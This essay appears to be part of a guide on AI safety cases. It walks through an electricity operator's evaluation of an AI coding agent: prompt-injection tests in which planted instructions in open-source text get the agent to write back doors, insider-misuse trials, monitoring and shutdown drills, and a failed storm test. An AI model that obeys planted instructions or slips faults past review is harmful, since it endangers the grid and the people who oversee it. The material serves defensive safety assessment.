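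The argument depends on four claims: the agent's repairs don't introduce dangerous faults, an outsider can't turn the agent against the company, an employee can't use it to prepare an attack without being noticed, and if any of these first three claims fails, staff will find out and stop the agent in time.

The operator's model has hacking skills similar to Astra's, so the operator makes no inability argument and assumes that the agent could attack the grid if it gained access. It also tests whether the agent does its job well. Engineers plant 200 known flaws in copies of the company's software, and the agent finds 170 of them, compared with 90 for the scanning tool already in use. They also install 300 of the agent's repairs in a copy of the business systems. None causes a fault, so the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of faulty repairs is no more than about 1%. It can accept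 that rate for billing software because staff can reverse a bad repair within minutes.

### An outsider and an insider

An outsider without an account could hide instructions in the large amount of text the agent reads that strangers wrote, such as comments in open-source software. For the attack to succeed, the agent would have to read the instructions, obey them, and write a back door into a repair. Two engineers would then have to miss it, and the attacker would have to get from a business system to the control network.

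The operator hires testers to plant 400 such instructions. The agent obeys six, and the engineers catch all six repairs. Six catches are weak evidence that the engineers are reliable, but none of the 400 attempts got past both the agent and the engineers. This puts the upper bound on the chance that a single attempt succeeds at about 0.75%, provided that real attackers are no better than the testers and the engineers stay as alert as they were during the test.

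But attackers can try again. At 0.75% per attempt, 100 attempts would give them about a 53% chance of at least one back door. The operator therefore updates the package store only once a month and drops any supplier whose text contained a planted instruction. Its security team estimates that this limits attackers to about 20 attempts a year, which lowers the chance to at most 14%.

The insider is an engineer with a grudge who knows the company's systems and can enter its buildings, but probably couldn't write an attack on substation equipment. The agent could supply that skill, so it may help the insider more than it would help a professional hacker, who already has the skill but lacks access.

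To make this harder, the operator allows the agent to write working attacks only in sessions that two engineers open together. Each engineer can see findings only for the systems they look after. Five trusted employees then spend two weeks each trying to get a usable attack out of the building. None succeeds, but one photographs a description of a flaw on the screen. No software can prevent that, so the operator sets a deadline for repairing each serious flaw, after which a stolen description is much less useful. Because five people are too few to estimate a success rate, the operator records the result as a list of methods that failed.

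### Watching the agent and stopping it

The operator sets its monitoring targets before the trial begins and then runs a month of drills:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions monitored, checked against the register of credentials | All | All |
| Planted harmful sessions flagged | At least 90% | 96 of 100 |
| False alarms | No more than 5 a day | About 2 a day |
| Longest wait between a flag and human review | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
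| Longest wait between an order to stop and a stopped agent | 1 minute | 20 seconds |

The 95% confidence interval for the flagging rate runs from about 90% to 99%, so the monitor only just meets the target. The operator has an easier task than a public chatbot service, though, because the operator's engineers run about 200 sessions a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% produces about two false alarms a day, and a person can read both sessions in full.

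Any of the twelve engineers can stop the agent at any hour by cancelling its credentials, and so can the supervisor on duty in the control room, which is staffed day and night. None of them has to give a reason first. If the agent tries to contact anything outside its boundary, software cancels the credentials. Stopping the agent can't interrupt the electricity supply, because no live system depends on it. The head of security and the chief engineer must both agree before it is restarted, and neither has a bonus that depends on how many flaws the company repairs.

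### The test that fails

The agent also repairs 60 flaws in control software, and engineers install the repaired programs in a laboratory copy of a substation. All 60 pass their ordinary tests. The engineers then simulate a storm, in which many pieces of equipment send messages at once, and three of the programs respond too slowly. In a real substation, equipment that must disconnect a damaged line within a fraction of a second would have done so late. The two reviewing engineers had approved two of those three repairs.

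This defeats the claim that the agent's repairs don't introduce dangerous faults, at least for control software. Human review was supposed to be the protection, and it let through 2 repairs in 60. The operator had expected to install about 100 such repairs a year, which would mean three or four dangerous ones. If one in 50 of those led to a large power cut, the added risk would be about 1 in 15 a year:

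100 × (2/60) × (1/50) ≈ 0.067

The limit was 1 in 500. Adding a storm test to the routine checks would probably catch these faults, but the engineers don't know what other conditions they have failed to simulate.

So the operator narrows the approval. For six months, the agent may find and repair flaws in business software. It may also look for flaws in copies of control software and report them, but engineers and the equipment's manufacturers will write those repairs. The evidence about outsiders, insiders and monitoring still supports this narrower use. To regain approval for control repairs, the agent would have to produce 300 new ones that all pass the storm test and tests under conditions chosen by outside engineers. Even if all 300 passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would only fall to 1%, so the operator would also need a way to install each repair at one substation first and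 reverse it quickly.

People write repairs more slowly than the agent would, so under the narrower approval, flaws in control software will stay open longer while attackers get better agents of their own. But the operator will at least know about those flaws and can disconnect or watch the affected equipment until they are fixed. The narrower approval therefore seems clearly better than either rejecting the agent or approving the original plan.

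### What ends the approval

The approval depends on facts that will change. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a similar rule for developers. OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, and it reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The operator lists in advance which changes end its approval and what the agent may do until someone has repeated the relevant tests:

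| Change | What staff must test again | What the agent may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or further training | Everything | Nothing, unless the developer still offers the old version |
| A new tool, permission or network route | The outsider and insider pathways, and monitoring | Work without the new access |
| A different monitor | Monitoring | Work only while a person watches |
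| A published attack that makes the model obey planted instructions | The outsider pathway | Read only the company's own code |
| A serious incident here or at another customer | Whatever the incident calls into question | Nothing until the head of security has reviewed it |
| Six months without any of these | Samples from every test | Continue for up to two weeks |

The operator can act on the first row only if it hears about new versions, so its contract fixes the model version and requires 30 days' notice of any change and prompt notice of incidents elsewhere. A single electricity company may struggle to get such terms from a large developer. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their own purchasing, with especially strong ones for areas such as health and defence. Public utilities could likewise seek these terms by buying together.

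An outside auditor may inspect the full log of every session, which a separate team stores where the agent can't alter it. The auditor also gets the register of credentials, the name of everyone who approved a repair, the times of all alerts and responses, the testers' transcripts, and the results of failed tests. Without the failed results, a company could run a test ten times and report only the one good result.

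### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this objection in 2011 and preferred that engineers try to show that a system is unsafe.

The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the plane, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. The electricity operator could easily make the same mistake, because its engineers want the agent and 300 clean repairs to billing software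 would have made them optimistic about using it on substations.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues propose that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which a second team argues that the system is dangerous. In the electricity example, that team would be the natural one to propose the storm test. It needs its own budget, the right to run tests, and direct access to the board. The operator can also set its limits before anyone sees the results, so that its engineers can't decide afterwards that two bad repairs in 60 are acceptable.

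These measures reduce the bias but don't remove it, since the second team still works for the company and may not want to ruin a popular project. The alternatives have the same bias. A developer that publishes only test scores has also chosen which tests to run, and readers can't see how it got from the scores to its decision. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted them to be shorter, understandable to the people running the equipment, and renamed "risk cases".

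### Are the probabilities guesses?

Some of them are. Take the outsider pathway, to which the operator allots half of its 1-in-500 limit, or 1 in 1,000 a year. The tests and the estimate of 20 attempts put the chance of a back door at no more than 14%. The operator also has to know how likely a back door in a business system is to lead to a large power cut. Its engineers suggest 1 in 200, which gives

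0.14 × (1/200) = 0.0007, or about 1 in 1,400 a year

That is within the limit. But nobody has measured the 1 in 200 figure, and if the correct figure is 1 in 20, the risk is about 1 in 140 and the claim fails. A critic could fairly say that the engineers determined the result by choosing 1 in 200.

The guess about control repairs matters much less. The engineers assumed that one dangerous repair in 50 would cause a large power cut, and that estimate would have to be more than 30 times too high for the risk to fall below 1 in 500. The decision to keep the agent away from those repairs therefore doesn't depend on the exact estimate.

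The best use of the arithmetic is to find out which guesses the decision depends on. Here it depends on a guess about the barrier between the operator's business and control networks, which none of the operator's tests of the agent had examined. A board that refused to use numbers would still be relying on this barrier, probably without noticing. The operator can hire testers, give them a foothold in the business network, and see whether they can cross into the control network. If they can, the operator has to fix the barrier before the agent starts work. If they fail after a month of trying, the 1 in 200 estimate becomes more reasonable, though it is still a guess.
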